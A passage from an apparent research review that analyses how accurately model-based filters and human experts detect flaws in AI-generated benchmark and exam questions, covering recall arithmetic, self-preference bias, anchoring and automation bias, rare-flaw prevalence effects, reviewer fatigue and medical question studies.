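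Cho and Lee emphasise that only 20 of the 480 items, or 4.2%, had flaws that the filters missed. This figure is correct but easy to misread, because half of the items had failed the filter and so couldn't be misses. Someone deciding whether to trust the output needs the flawed share of the passed items, which is 6.7% for facts and 10% for questions. If the researchers had sampled 400 rejected and 80 accepted items, the same filters would have had a "miss rate" of about 1.4%.

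Because the sample was balanced, its recall must be reweighted to reflect the share of items the filters actually flagged. Recall would be much lower if that share were only 20%, but RARE's filters flagged 42% to 44% of the facts in the three specialised fields. For questions in those fields, Cho and Lee report that at least one of the ten versions passed in 48% of cases, so at most 48% of all versions passed and the filter flagged at least 52%. At those rates, recall is about 87% for facts and at least 85% for questions, close to the published figures.

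By the same rough calculation, at least 31% of GPT-5's questions were flawed before filtering, compared with 10% afterwards. The filter also threw away at least 37% of the good questions. The share of flawed questions in the finished benchmark may be lower than 10%, because the pipeline then ranked the surviving versions and kept only the best one from each set.

### What high recall costs

Cho and Lee accept this waste because a flawed question would directly damage the measurement. The argument is sound for a filter like theirs, but high recall doesn't guarantee a benchmark free of flawed questions.

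*FALCON* (Lee, Rumsey and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters on the same 181 generated pairs, each a plain-language question and a database query that should answer it. The pairs were meant for training models rather than testing them, but filtering them is similar to checking an answer key. People had found that 28 of the queries did not match their questions.

| Filter | Flawed pairs caught | Good pairs kept | Flawed share of passed pairs |
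|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on correct and corrupted pairs | 20 of 28 (71%) | 142 of 153 (93%) | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| Llama 3 70B judges the pair | 8 of 28 (29%) | 146 of 153 (95%) | 20 of 166 (12%) |
| A 70B Llama model must reproduce the query | 26 of 28 (93%) | 15 of 153 (10%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| The generator, after further training, must reproduce the query | 28 of 28 (100%) | 6 of 153 (4%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |

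These counts follow from the percentages Lee and colleagues publish. They use "recall" for the share of good pairs kept and "specificity" for the measure labeled "flawed pairs caught" in the table.

One filter caught 93% of the flawed pairs and another caught 29%, yet about 12% of the pairs that passed each filter were flawed, because the stricter one also rejected nearly all the good pairs. The filter with perfect recall passed only six of 181 pairs, too few to show that its output is clean. The trained classifier offered the best compromise, although Lee and colleagues report each filter at its best threshold, which may overstate their performance.

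Lee and colleagues say that the classifier reduced the share of flawed pairs from 16% to 4%. The 4% matches the eight flawed pairs it missed divided by all 181 pairs, the same choice of denominator as in RARE's 4.2%. Of the 150 pairs that passed, 5.3% were flawed.

### Which good items a filter throws away

Generating replacements for lost questions is cheap, but it doesn't help if the filter mainly rejects good questions that are hard or unusual.

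This has a plausible explanation. *BioGraphletQA* (Jonker, Martins and Matos, 2026) generated biomedical questions from small networks of linked facts, such as a drug, a gene and a disease. Its filter had a model answer each question from general knowledge, without seeing the network, and compare its answer with the original. A correct answer that rests on a little-known fact could easily fail this test. The filter accepted only 45% of the question-answer pairs, and another 6% produced output that the software couldn't read.

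A domain expert who didn't know the filter's verdicts then rated 78 accepted and 28 rejected pairs. The accepted pairs scored much higher, so the filter did detect differences in quality, but six of the 78 accepted answers scored below 3 out of 5 for scientific validity. Jonker and colleagues report the scores as distributions, which don't show how many rejected pairs were good or whether the good ones were unusual.

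Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, trained a classifier on accepted and rejected school exam items. The classifier gave higher rejection probabilities to items that fewer students answered correctly (a correlation of −0.30). Part of this correlation is legitimate, since test developers do retire items for being too hard. The correlation also fits the finding by Yuan and colleagues that a model rated harder mathematics questions as less sound.

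In RARE, the share of Wikipedia question sets with a surviving version fell from 71% when the question needed one fact to 47% when it needed four. For financial questions, the share was 51% in both cases. The drop for Wikipedia questions could mean that GPT-5 makes more mistakes on complicated questions or that GPT-5 Nano wrongly rejects more of them.

Filtering doesn't have to make a dataset easier. Lee and colleagues found that the complexity of their questions and queries did not decline after filtering. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) generates questions about German law at four levels of difficulty and uses the filter only to remove bad ones. With difficulty labels like these, a builder can count the questions at each level before and after filtering and generate more where too few remain. This does not help if the filter removes the most unusual questions within a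 level.

Cho and Lee could run a more direct test with the questions they already have. Their reviewers found 59 good questions among those the filter rejected and 108 among those it accepted. If search systems do worse on the 59 than on the 108, the filter is making the benchmark easier.

### Audits that check mostly one pile

A sample of rejected items can be misleading even when it contains almost no errors. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 screen 2,245 papers for a literature review. The same arithmetic applies to screening test items. The model kept 178 papers and excluded 2,067. Mughal and Bilal then judged all 178 and a random 10% of the excluded papers, without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

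They agreed on 115 relevant papers, and the model had kept 114 of them, so its recall (the share of relevant papers kept) was 99.1%. For test questions, the equivalent would be the share of good questions that the filter keeps.

The one relevant paper that the model had excluded was found in a 10% sample of the excluded papers, which suggests there were about ten in total. That would make 124 relevant papers in all and put recall at 92%. Mughal and Bilal make the same projection, estimating about nine more misses among the 1,860 papers that nobody re-read, with a range from zero to about 50. At the top of that range, recall would be only 69%.

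The human verdicts were also less certain than they look. Mughal and Bilal kept 114 distinct papers based on titles and abstracts but included only 54 of them after reading the full texts, mostly because the titles and abstracts had not shown whether a paper met a key criterion. The 99.1% therefore measures agreement with people who had the same limited information as the model. The same problem arises when experts check a test question against only the document that the screening model used.

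Other audits cover only the questions that the screening model accepted. For *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), reviewers read 150 generated forecasting questions that a model judge had approved and found no errors. This puts an upper bound of 1.98%, at 95% confidence, on the rate of flaws remaining after screening. The paper mistakenly describes this as a bound on the judge's false negative rate. A judge that approved everything would get the same result if the generator made no mistakes.

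An audit of both accepted and rejected items isn't much use if it is too small. In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A*, GPT-5 accepted 1,024 of 2,258 human-written pairs of questions and database queries. A human check of 30 pairs, scaled up to the full set, suggests that GPT-5 rejected about 83% of the bad pairs and about 39% of the good ones. But the sample included only 15 accepted pairs, two of them bad, so the flawed share of the released set could be anywhere from about 4% to 38%.

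Precision can be low even when builders choose items for review by a sensible rule. For *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), people examined 237 facts whose questions every model in a group had answered incorrectly, and removed only 43.

### Flaws that models tend to miss

A filter that catches one kind of flaw well can miss another entirely. *CODE-GEN* (Duan, Nwanganga and Wang, 2026) had six experienced programming teachers judge 288 AI-generated multiple-choice questions for students. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, and GPT-5-mini judged them on seven criteria, with tools for running code and doing arithmetic.

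The paper's main result is a "success rate" of 79.9% to 98.6%, depending on the criterion. This is the share of questions that both the model and the teacher approved, so it is high whenever most questions are good. The published percentages can also be used to work out how the model did on the bad questions. Figures marked "about" are estimates from average agreement rates.

| Criterion | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | Good items flagged |
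|---|---|---|---|
| The question is clear | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| The code is valid and suits the concept | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| The question fits the learning objective | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The marked answer is correct | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| The explanation of the correct answer is good | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| The explanations of the wrong answers are good | about 10 | 27 | about 3 |
| The wrong options are plausible and useful | about 8 | 45 | about 5 |

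GPT-5-mini caught two thirds of the wrong answer keys, the type of flaw that running the code should help most to detect. It caught none of the unclear questions and none of the faulty code examples. Duan and colleagues count clarity and code validity among the system's strengths, and the generator did produce few such flaws. The evidence for the filter is much less encouraging, although 16 flaws across three criteria are too few for a firm estimate.

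Of the tasks that matter for benchmarks, the model did worst at judging wrong options, where it caught only about 15% of the flaws. A good wrong option reflects a mistake that students really make, and teachers have seen those mistakes. In a benchmark, implausible options let a model find the answer by elimination. But the teachers' standard is stricter than a benchmark needs, since an option can be hard to eliminate without being useful for teaching.

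These figures may also be too favourable to the model, because the teachers saw its verdict and reasons beside each question and had to write an explanation only when they disagreed.

Models were similarly lenient in a much smaller study by Kim, Khalil and Shin (2025), *Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items*. One expert and four OpenAI models rated 18 generated questions for 12- to 14-year-olds on a three-point scale. The expert gave the lowest rating to 11% of items on several components, while the models hardly ever used it. Among other things, the expert objected to needlessly technical words, answers that appeared verbatim in the passage and culturally one-sided content. A program could find verbatim answers, but judging the other two problems requires knowledge of the readers. Some of the difference in ratings may be because this one expert was unusually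 strict.

### Filters trained on past decisions

A benchmark builder with a large record of accepted and rejected items can train a filter on it instead of writing criteria. Maeda and Lu had 52,759 English and mathematics items from a US school testing programme, which had permanently rejected 34% of them. Their best model combined the text of each item with a short critique by Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Qwen3-0.6B did no better than chance when asked to accept or reject items without training for the task.

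| Flag an item when its rejection probability is at least | Rejected items caught | Good items wrongly flagged | Rejected share of passed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| 25% | 90% | 58% | 11% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures and the 34% base rate. Lowering the threshold loses about three good items for each additional bad one caught. Maeda and Lu suggest that this is worthwhile for generated items, which take less effort to make than to review. The higher threshold makes more sense for items that took a teacher an afternoon to write.

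The labels come from real decisions, often made after thousands of students had tried the items, so some reflect faults that no reviewer would notice by reading the item. Others reflect rejections unrelated to the text, such as those for corrupted data, which a filter that reads only the text shouldn't be expected to find. The model was given no reading passages, pictures or answer keys, so it couldn't check an answer against its key. The missing passages may also explain why it did worse in English than in mathematics.

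The model was particularly poor at finding items that the programme had rejected over bias, sensitivity, fairness or accessibility, catching 27% of them at the higher threshold. This figure is uncertain because only 19% of the rejected test items had a usable recorded reason. Still, a filter trained on past decisions will learn most about the common reasons for rejection, and benchmark builders may care most about some that are rare.

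The items in that study came from an ordinary exam bank. *Scalable Human–AI Workflow for Middle School Math Question Creation* is closer to the two-stage pipeline, because educators reviewed 5,634 mathematics questions written by GPT-4. They labelled each one as usable, in need of revision or beyond repair. A classifier trained on 376 features of the questions then removed those beyond repair with 92% accuracy and separated usable questions from those needing revision with 82% accuracy.

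The classifier's 92% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the questions were unfixable. If 8% were, a filter that never flagged anything would also be 92% accurate. The same accuracy would be excellent if half were unfixable. The study's abstract gives neither this share nor the classifier's recall.

### Models, novices and experts

When a model is compared with only one expert, disagreement could mean that the model is poor or that the expert is strict. Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026), in *Survey question evaluation at scale*, compared models with both novices and experts. They used survey questions, which have no right answer, so their results apply to the clarity and wording of benchmark questions but not to their answer keys.

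GPT-4, graduate students and an expert reviewed 118 draft questions using a standard checklist of 27 possible problems, such as vague terms, unfair assumptions and overlapping response options. GPT-4 flagged an average of 3.5 problems per question, the students 6.3 and the expert 12.1. The students were reviewing their own questions, which may have made them more forgiving.

The published agreement rates imply that GPT-4 flagged about 23% of the problems that the expert flagged, while the students flagged about 36%. They also imply that about 80% of GPT-4's flags matched the expert's, compared with 69% of the students'. GPT-4's flags were therefore quite reliable, but it missed most of what the expert flagged.

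On a subset of 30 questions, Roberts and colleagues added a newer model, an untrained research assistant and two more experts:

| Reviewer | Problems flagged per question | Approximate share of the main expert's problems also flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.3 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.1 | 36% |
| Research assistant | 6.4 | 29% |
| Students | 6.5 | 37% |
| Second expert | 7.3 | 50% |
| Third expert | 10.6 | 62% |
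| Main expert | 11.3 | – |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about as thorough as the students and flagged nearly as many problems as the least critical expert. A later model or a prompt that asks for more criticism might close the gap, although Roberts and colleagues had already revised their prompt for that purpose. The other experts missed between 38% and 50% of what the main expert flagged. More flags aren't necessarily better, since the checklist covers risks, and some of the 11.3 problems per question that the main expert flagged may never have troubled a respondent.

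The two models agreed with the three experts on 69% of decisions, and the experts agreed with one another on 72%. Much of this agreement is on problems that neither reviewer flagged, so the similar rates make the models look more interchangeable with experts than they are.

GPT-4 was especially weak on sensitive questions, where it flagged 8% of the possible problems and the expert flagged 46%. This resembles Maeda and Lu's result for bias and fairness. In both cases, the reviewer has to imagine how a particular person would react to the question.

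Models are sometimes stricter reviewers than experts. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Metheney and Yehle that used a shortened version of the same checklist on 262 questions. The model flagged problems that the human expert had not in about 15% of cases, and the expert flagged problems that the model had missed in about 5%. A filter's strictness depends on the model, the prompt and the person it is compared with, so a builder can't reuse a recall figure from another project.

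### Do models favour their own questions?

Many pipelines use related models to generate and filter questions. RARE used GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano, and CODE-GEN used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. If a model is more likely to approve flawed questions written by a related model, these filters will miss more flaws than a filter from another company would.

There is good evidence of this tendency in other tasks. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that Gemini, GPT and Claude each favoured their own translations when acting as judges, even when people had written the original texts. *Silencer* (2025) found a separate bias in tests of mathematics and language understanding, where models tended to do too well on benchmarks they had generated. A perfectly neutral filter can leave that bias in place, because a sound question can still suit the model that wrote it.

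Neither result measures whether a model overlooks flaws in its own test questions, and direct evidence on screening seems to be lacking. A judge of translations chooses the better text, so a preference for a familiar style directly affects the verdict. That preference has less effect on a filter that checks whether a question leaks its answer. The filter may still share the generator's factual mistakes, which would be indistinguishable from a style preference in the results.

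*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of model judges, measures self-preference in a way that builders could adapt. It calculates how much more a judge favours a related model's responses than people do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. Suppose experts accept 80% of a generator's questions, a filter from the same family passes 92%, and unrelated filters pass 86% on average. The related filter passes 12 points more than the experts and the unrelated filters pass 6 points more, which leaves 6 points of possible self-preference. The subtraction matters because some bad questions get past every model. A builder should also compare the filters' recall on the flawed questions, since extra approvals do no harm if they go to good questions.

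Until someone runs that test, builders have to rely on precautions. For Cookie-Bench, a second model re-judged some of the requests that the first had accepted. Builders can also choose a filter from another company, but that filter may be worse at finding errors. Duan and colleagues compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and chose GPT-5-mini, which detected errors most reliably.

A builder can also limit what the generator writes. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark about body movements in first-person video, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write questions and later tested the same model on them. Gemini only filled in templates, and fixed rules produced the right and wrong answers from existing annotations. This leaves little of the model's own style for a filter or a test-taker to recognise, but it works only where such annotations exist.

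## Experiments on people who review machine output

Tests of a filter usually treat human verdicts as correct, but the experts in LG-Bench and CODE-GEN read the models' verdicts and reasons before giving their own. If reviewers tend to agree with what they read, they will miss many of the flaws the model missed, and the second stage will not be an independent check.

Anchoring is the tendency to be swayed by the first answer one sees. Automation bias is a related tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the reviewers are.

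No published experiment appears to have measured either tendency in experts who review generated benchmark items. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) provides a suitable design. Professional assessors judged search results that a model had already filtered, and they saw the model's labels in one condition but not in another. Until someone does the same with test items, the evidence has to come from people who check other kinds of machine output.

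### Suggestions that reviewers see first

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers made over 7,000 annotations. The main dataset was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt with themes from a list of 20, such as "not wanting to get the virus", and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

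A control group worked without help. The other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels in one of three forms: as a list under the excerpt, as the same list with a note that it came from an AI, or already highlighted in the answer form. The researchers also repeated the first form with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and with a second set of conversations from Boston.

They had predicted that suggestions would save time, but the assisted groups were slower. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without help, 66 with highlighted labels, about 78 with either list from GPT-4 and 91 with Llama's list. The assisted groups probably spent some of the extra time on a question that only they had to answer, about how useful the suggestions were. On the New York data, every assisted group reported more confidence in its answers than the unassisted group, but did no better or worse on questions that checked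 whether people had understood the task.

The suggestions had a large effect on the labels. The crowd chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels without seeing them and 81% to 87% when it could see them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The unaided crowd applied one theme, basing decisions on data, to four excerpts, while a crowd that had seen GPT-4's list applied it to 19.

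Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against these labels, as in a benchmark, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided crowd's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. A benchmark builder who shows reviewers a model's proposed answers and later tests that model could therefore overstate the model's ability considerably, even if five people have approved every answer.

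The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. The themes are open to interpretation, the unaided crowdworkers often disagreed with each other, and there were no independently verified labels to compare with. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unaided crowd, which could mean that they shared a bias or that they were both better at the task. The models are also old. An expert checking a calculation has better grounds for disagreeing with a model than a crowdworker deciding what a conversation is about, so the shift would probably be smaller for most test items. It might be just as large for judgments such as whether a detail is trivial.

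Agreement between reviewers is a poor safeguard against this. All five annotators chose the same suggested label 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time when the form highlighted GPT-4's labels. Their agreement rose because they had all seen the same suggestions. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a much smaller example. Four people rated a conference paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the same AI-written critique, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

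### Experts and planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) came closer to an expert reviewer's situation by deliberately inserting errors and counting how many people noticed. EduPanel is a system in which three AI agents score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, pacing and use of examples. Twelve people with degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with its reasons, rated their agreement with it on a five-point scale, and could change their own score.

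The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong and asked them to verify its scores rather than copy them, but didn't tell them that anyone had tampered with the scores. After screening, 26 planted errors remained for the analysis. The researchers counted an error as caught if the expert gave it an agreement rating of 1 or 2.

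| AI score shown to the experts | Share they disagreed with |
|---|---|
| Planted error, 2 points off | 29% |
| Planted error, 3 points off | 41% |
| Planted error, 4 points off | 55% |
| All planted errors | 44% |
| Correct score | 10% |

The 44% catch rate is the average for a single expert, and it depends on the cut-off the researchers chose. Counting a neutral rating of 3 as a catch would raise both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Dong and colleagues therefore also report the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't need a cut-off. Its value of 0.77 means that, given a planted error and a correct score picked at random, the expert agrees less with the planted error 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

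For a benchmark, a 10% false-alarm rate matters as much as the missed errors. If experts with these rates reviewed the 7,100 passed items in the running example, of which 300 are flawed, they would reject 132 flawed items and 680 good ones. Deleting every rejected item would therefore remove about five good questions for each flawed one, but sending the rejections to a second expert could recover most of the good ones.

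The experts were much better at keeping their own scores than at spotting the AI's errors. They changed 21% of their scores where they saw a planted error, and only 17% of those changes, about 11 of the 312 scores, went towards the planted value. Dong and colleagues remark that experts often recognised a problem without revising their own rating, but keeping one's rating is usually the right response to a bad suggestion.

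This was an easier test than reviewing benchmark items in several ways. The experts had formed an opinion before they saw the AI's. The researchers had also discarded planted errors that took knowledge from outside the video to detect, whereas detecting a wrong answer key often takes such knowledge. The difference showed when a biology video contained a real error, placing DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation in the blind round, though one noted that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI pointed out the mistake.

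This is also evidence that a model's comments can help. On the scores that the researchers had not tampered with, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's view. However, the reference scores came from a researcher who had read the AI's comments. When the references were based only on the experts' blind scores, the gain was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group scored the videos twice without help, so some of the gain may come from scoring them a second time. Agreement among the experts also rose, and the researchers treat this as independent evidence of a benefit, but Schroeder's crowdworkers also agreed more after they had all seen the same suggestions.

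### Errors that take understanding to find

The size of an error in points has no direct equivalent in a test item, but its type does. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error.

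People corrected 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, although the rules were on the screen. In another case, the AI's figure was right for a technical reason, but only 21% of people accepted it.

Every participant saw an AI suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have made without one. These results are often cited as evidence of automation bias, but the 31% may simply mean that the rules were hard. Comparisons within the experiment give better evidence of bias. People who had said in an earlier survey that they liked AI and automation overlooked more errors than sceptics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, nor did starting with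 three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones.

Beck and colleagues also asked half of the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's. This group rejected fewer suggestions, so it missed more errors but also kept more correct values. Its accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared in the regression analysis. The paper's abstract presents the missed errors as a harm. The extra work mainly made people more reluctant to object. That is a disadvantage if missing a flaw is worse than losing an item, and the same reluctance may have affected CODE-GEN's teachers, who had to explain only their disagreements.

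Having the source at hand doesn't solve the problem. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026), a model rewrote fictional CVs to fit job advertisements, and Takano then corrected 60 of the rewritten CVs against a list of every true claim in the original.

| Type of unsupported content | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names and contact details | 6 | 0 | 100% |
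| Qualifications or skills on a list of known traps | 47 | 14 | 70% |
| Existing claims inflated or altered | 94 | 34 | 64% |
| Limiting words dropped, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| Other new claims | 244 | 111 | 55% |

A model from another company did the counting, and the only reviewer was the author, who knew what the study was about. Even so, nearly half of the plausible additions remained after a check against the truth. A generated question that slightly overstates its source document's findings contains the same kind of error.

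### When help anchors and when it helps

Some of the best evidence for machine assistance comes from OpenAI, where researchers trained models to write critiques. In an early study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looked for faults in summaries. Those who had a model's critiques found about 50% more faults, and the gain was as large for deliberate faults in summaries written to mislead.

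McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied reviews of computer code. Their contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Some started from a blank page and others from a draft critique by CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques. The assisted reviews missed fewer serious bugs than the unaided ones, but they were no more complete than CriticGPT's critiques alone. The contractors improved the critiques by removing some reports of bugs that did not exist. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so the problems they considered came largely from its draft.

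The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it flagged an answer, a person reviewed the answer again with its critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor marked down 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first covers only the answers CriticGPT flagged. If it had flagged a quarter of the answers, both methods would have found problems in 6% of the total.

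In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested what kind of help works by changing only what reviewers saw. Reviewers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of crowdworkers correctly judged 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least sure, the crowd was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This supports having people review what a model is unsure about, even if the model is more accurate on average.

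The researchers then showed different groups different parts of the AI fact-checker's output on these uncertain sentences. Unaided individuals were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong. People who saw its search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 79% and 64% of the time, respectively. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out. The whole procedure reached 91.3% accuracy when it used a majority vote of people who had seen only the search results and quotations.

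The benefit had disappeared when the researchers later returned to the same pool of crowdworkers, whose unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75% to 83%. Evidence no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores now made people less accurate. Experts who already know how to check an item may likewise gain little from a model's opinion of it.

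The experiments that found anchoring differ from those that found a benefit in several ways at once:

| Task | Reviewers | What the model supplied | Own judgment first? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling conversations | Crowdworkers | Proposed labels | No | Labels moved sharply towards the model's |
| Checking facts | Crowdworkers | Evidence, reasons and verdict | No | Helped when the model was right, harmed when it was wrong |
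| Checking facts | Crowdworkers | Evidence only | No | Helped at first, without measurable harm |
| Reviewing code | Experienced programmers | A list of possible bugs | No | More complete reviews, but more invented bugs |
| Rating videos | People with teaching experience | Scores and reasons | Yes | Few scores moved towards planted errors |

An experiment has isolated only one of these differences, what the model supplies, and it seems to matter a great deal. A reviewer can look in the code for the particular fault that a critique names, but a verdict that an item is sound gives the reviewer nothing to check. In a pipeline where experts read the items that passed the filter, the model has judged nearly every item to be fine, so anchoring would make the experts miss flaws. With flagged items, anchoring might instead make them approve too few of the good ones.

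Reviewers who mark more errors haven't always found more errors themselves. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), annotators who started with a program's error marks ended up with three times as many marked errors as those who started from nothing, mainly because the program had suggested so many. The researchers found no sign that annotators relied on the program's marks more as they went on, but the annotators could have relied on them too much from the start.

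The type of reviewer may also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without bias all had specialists do tasks that matched their work, while most of the studies with clear bias used crowdworkers or gave specialists an unfamiliar task. The crowdworker results may therefore exaggerate how far a petroleum engineer would defer to a model on petroleum engineering. An engineer who reviews a question from a neighbouring field may behave more like the crowdworkers.

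### Rare flaws

A good filter leaves few flawed questions for reviewers to find, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, showed the effect in experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The second setting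 was also obviously an experiment, but one would expect people to be more careful with what they believe are real patients.

The items a filter flags and those it passes differ in a similar way. In the running example, 59% of flagged items are flawed, but only 4.2% of passed ones. If experts missed 20% of the flaws in flagged items, and their miss rate rose by the same factor as the radiologists' did, they would miss half of the flaws in passed items. The benchmark in which they review the passed items would then be 2.2% flawed, instead of the 0.9% expected if they still missed only 20%.

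Adding reviewers may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. The reason is simple arithmetic. If each of three independent reviewers catches a flaw with probability *p*, the majority catches it with probability:

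p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three experts make independent errors and each has less than a 50% chance of catching a flaw, a majority vote will catch fewer flaws than one expert would. At the rates from the EduPanel experiment, a majority of three would catch 41% of flaws, compared with 44% for one expert, but would wrongly reject only 3% of good items. If a single objection were enough to reject an item, the three would catch 82% of flaws and reject 27% of good items.

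In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues used feedback to change what people expected to see. On a medical labelling platform, 290 participants sorted cell images, 20% of which were cancerous. They also sorted images with known answers and got feedback on those. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous too, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half were cancerous, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms, even though the cells to be labelled were the same. How readily reviewers flag a problem evidently depends on how often recent feedback has shown them one.

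Other results are less consistent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases with known targets did no better than having two people screen each image. In *Hip fracture or not?*, specialists became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, but doctors from other fields became more willing. All of these tasks involve looking at pictures. Part of the effect may come from ending a visual search too soon, which is less likely with a short question. The other part, demanding more evidence before reporting a rare flaw, could apply equally to benchmark questions.

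### Fatigue

Fatigue is a plausible cause of missed flaws, but the evidence is thin. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average number of identical labels in a row grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. The trend was clear for only two of the three people. Nobody was assigned to long or short sessions, so other changes between the batches could explain the trend.

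Takano limited review sessions to about two and a half hours to avoid fatigue but still recorded three lapses: two texts confirmed without any edits and one skipped check. Practice can outweigh fatigue over longer periods, as it apparently did for the crowdworkers who got better at checking facts.

Long runs of the same verdict are a poor sign of reviewer fatigue when the items have already been filtered. If 4.2% of the passed items are flawed and a perfect reviewer reads them in random order, the average run of acceptances is about 24 items long. A tired reviewer who accepts everything would produce much the same verdicts for the first hour. If the items are in random order, a benchmark builder can instead compare the share that each reviewer rejects early and late in a session, though with so few flaws it would take several hundred items to see a difference.

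## Machine-written exam questions: expert verdicts, hours spent and trials with students

Teachers and examiners have tried AI-generated questions in real courses. Their studies record what experts did with each question and how people answered it, evidence that benchmark builders rarely collect. Much of this work comes from medicine, where exams need a steady supply of new questions.

### Why the share of usable questions varies so much

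Ould Ismail, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, had GPT-4 write questions for a hospital's weekly teaching sessions. In epilepsy, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to generate multiple-choice questions for epilepsy education*, asked seven newer models for 60 questions each. The experts' verdicts were very different:

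| | Clinical pathology (260 items) | Epilepsy (420 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Usable unchanged | 41.5% | 0.5% (2 items) |
| Usable after editing | 33.1% | 28.3% (minor revision only) |
| Not usable as drafted | 25.4% (discarded) | 71.2% (major revision needed) |

The epilepsy study used newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude-5, so the choice of models can't explain this gap. Different thresholds explain part of it. In the epilepsy study, two reviewers rated each question's overall usability from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as directly usable. In pathology, the reviewer was usually the teacher running that week's session, who decided whether to use the question. Pathology teachers could also choose not to use generated questions at all, so the reviewers may have been people who liked the idea.

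The first two rows add up to 75% for pathology and 29% for epilepsy, but the middle categories aren't equivalent. Pathology teachers sometimes made large edits, such as changing the options so that a different answer was best. The epilepsy reviewers would probably have called that a major revision.

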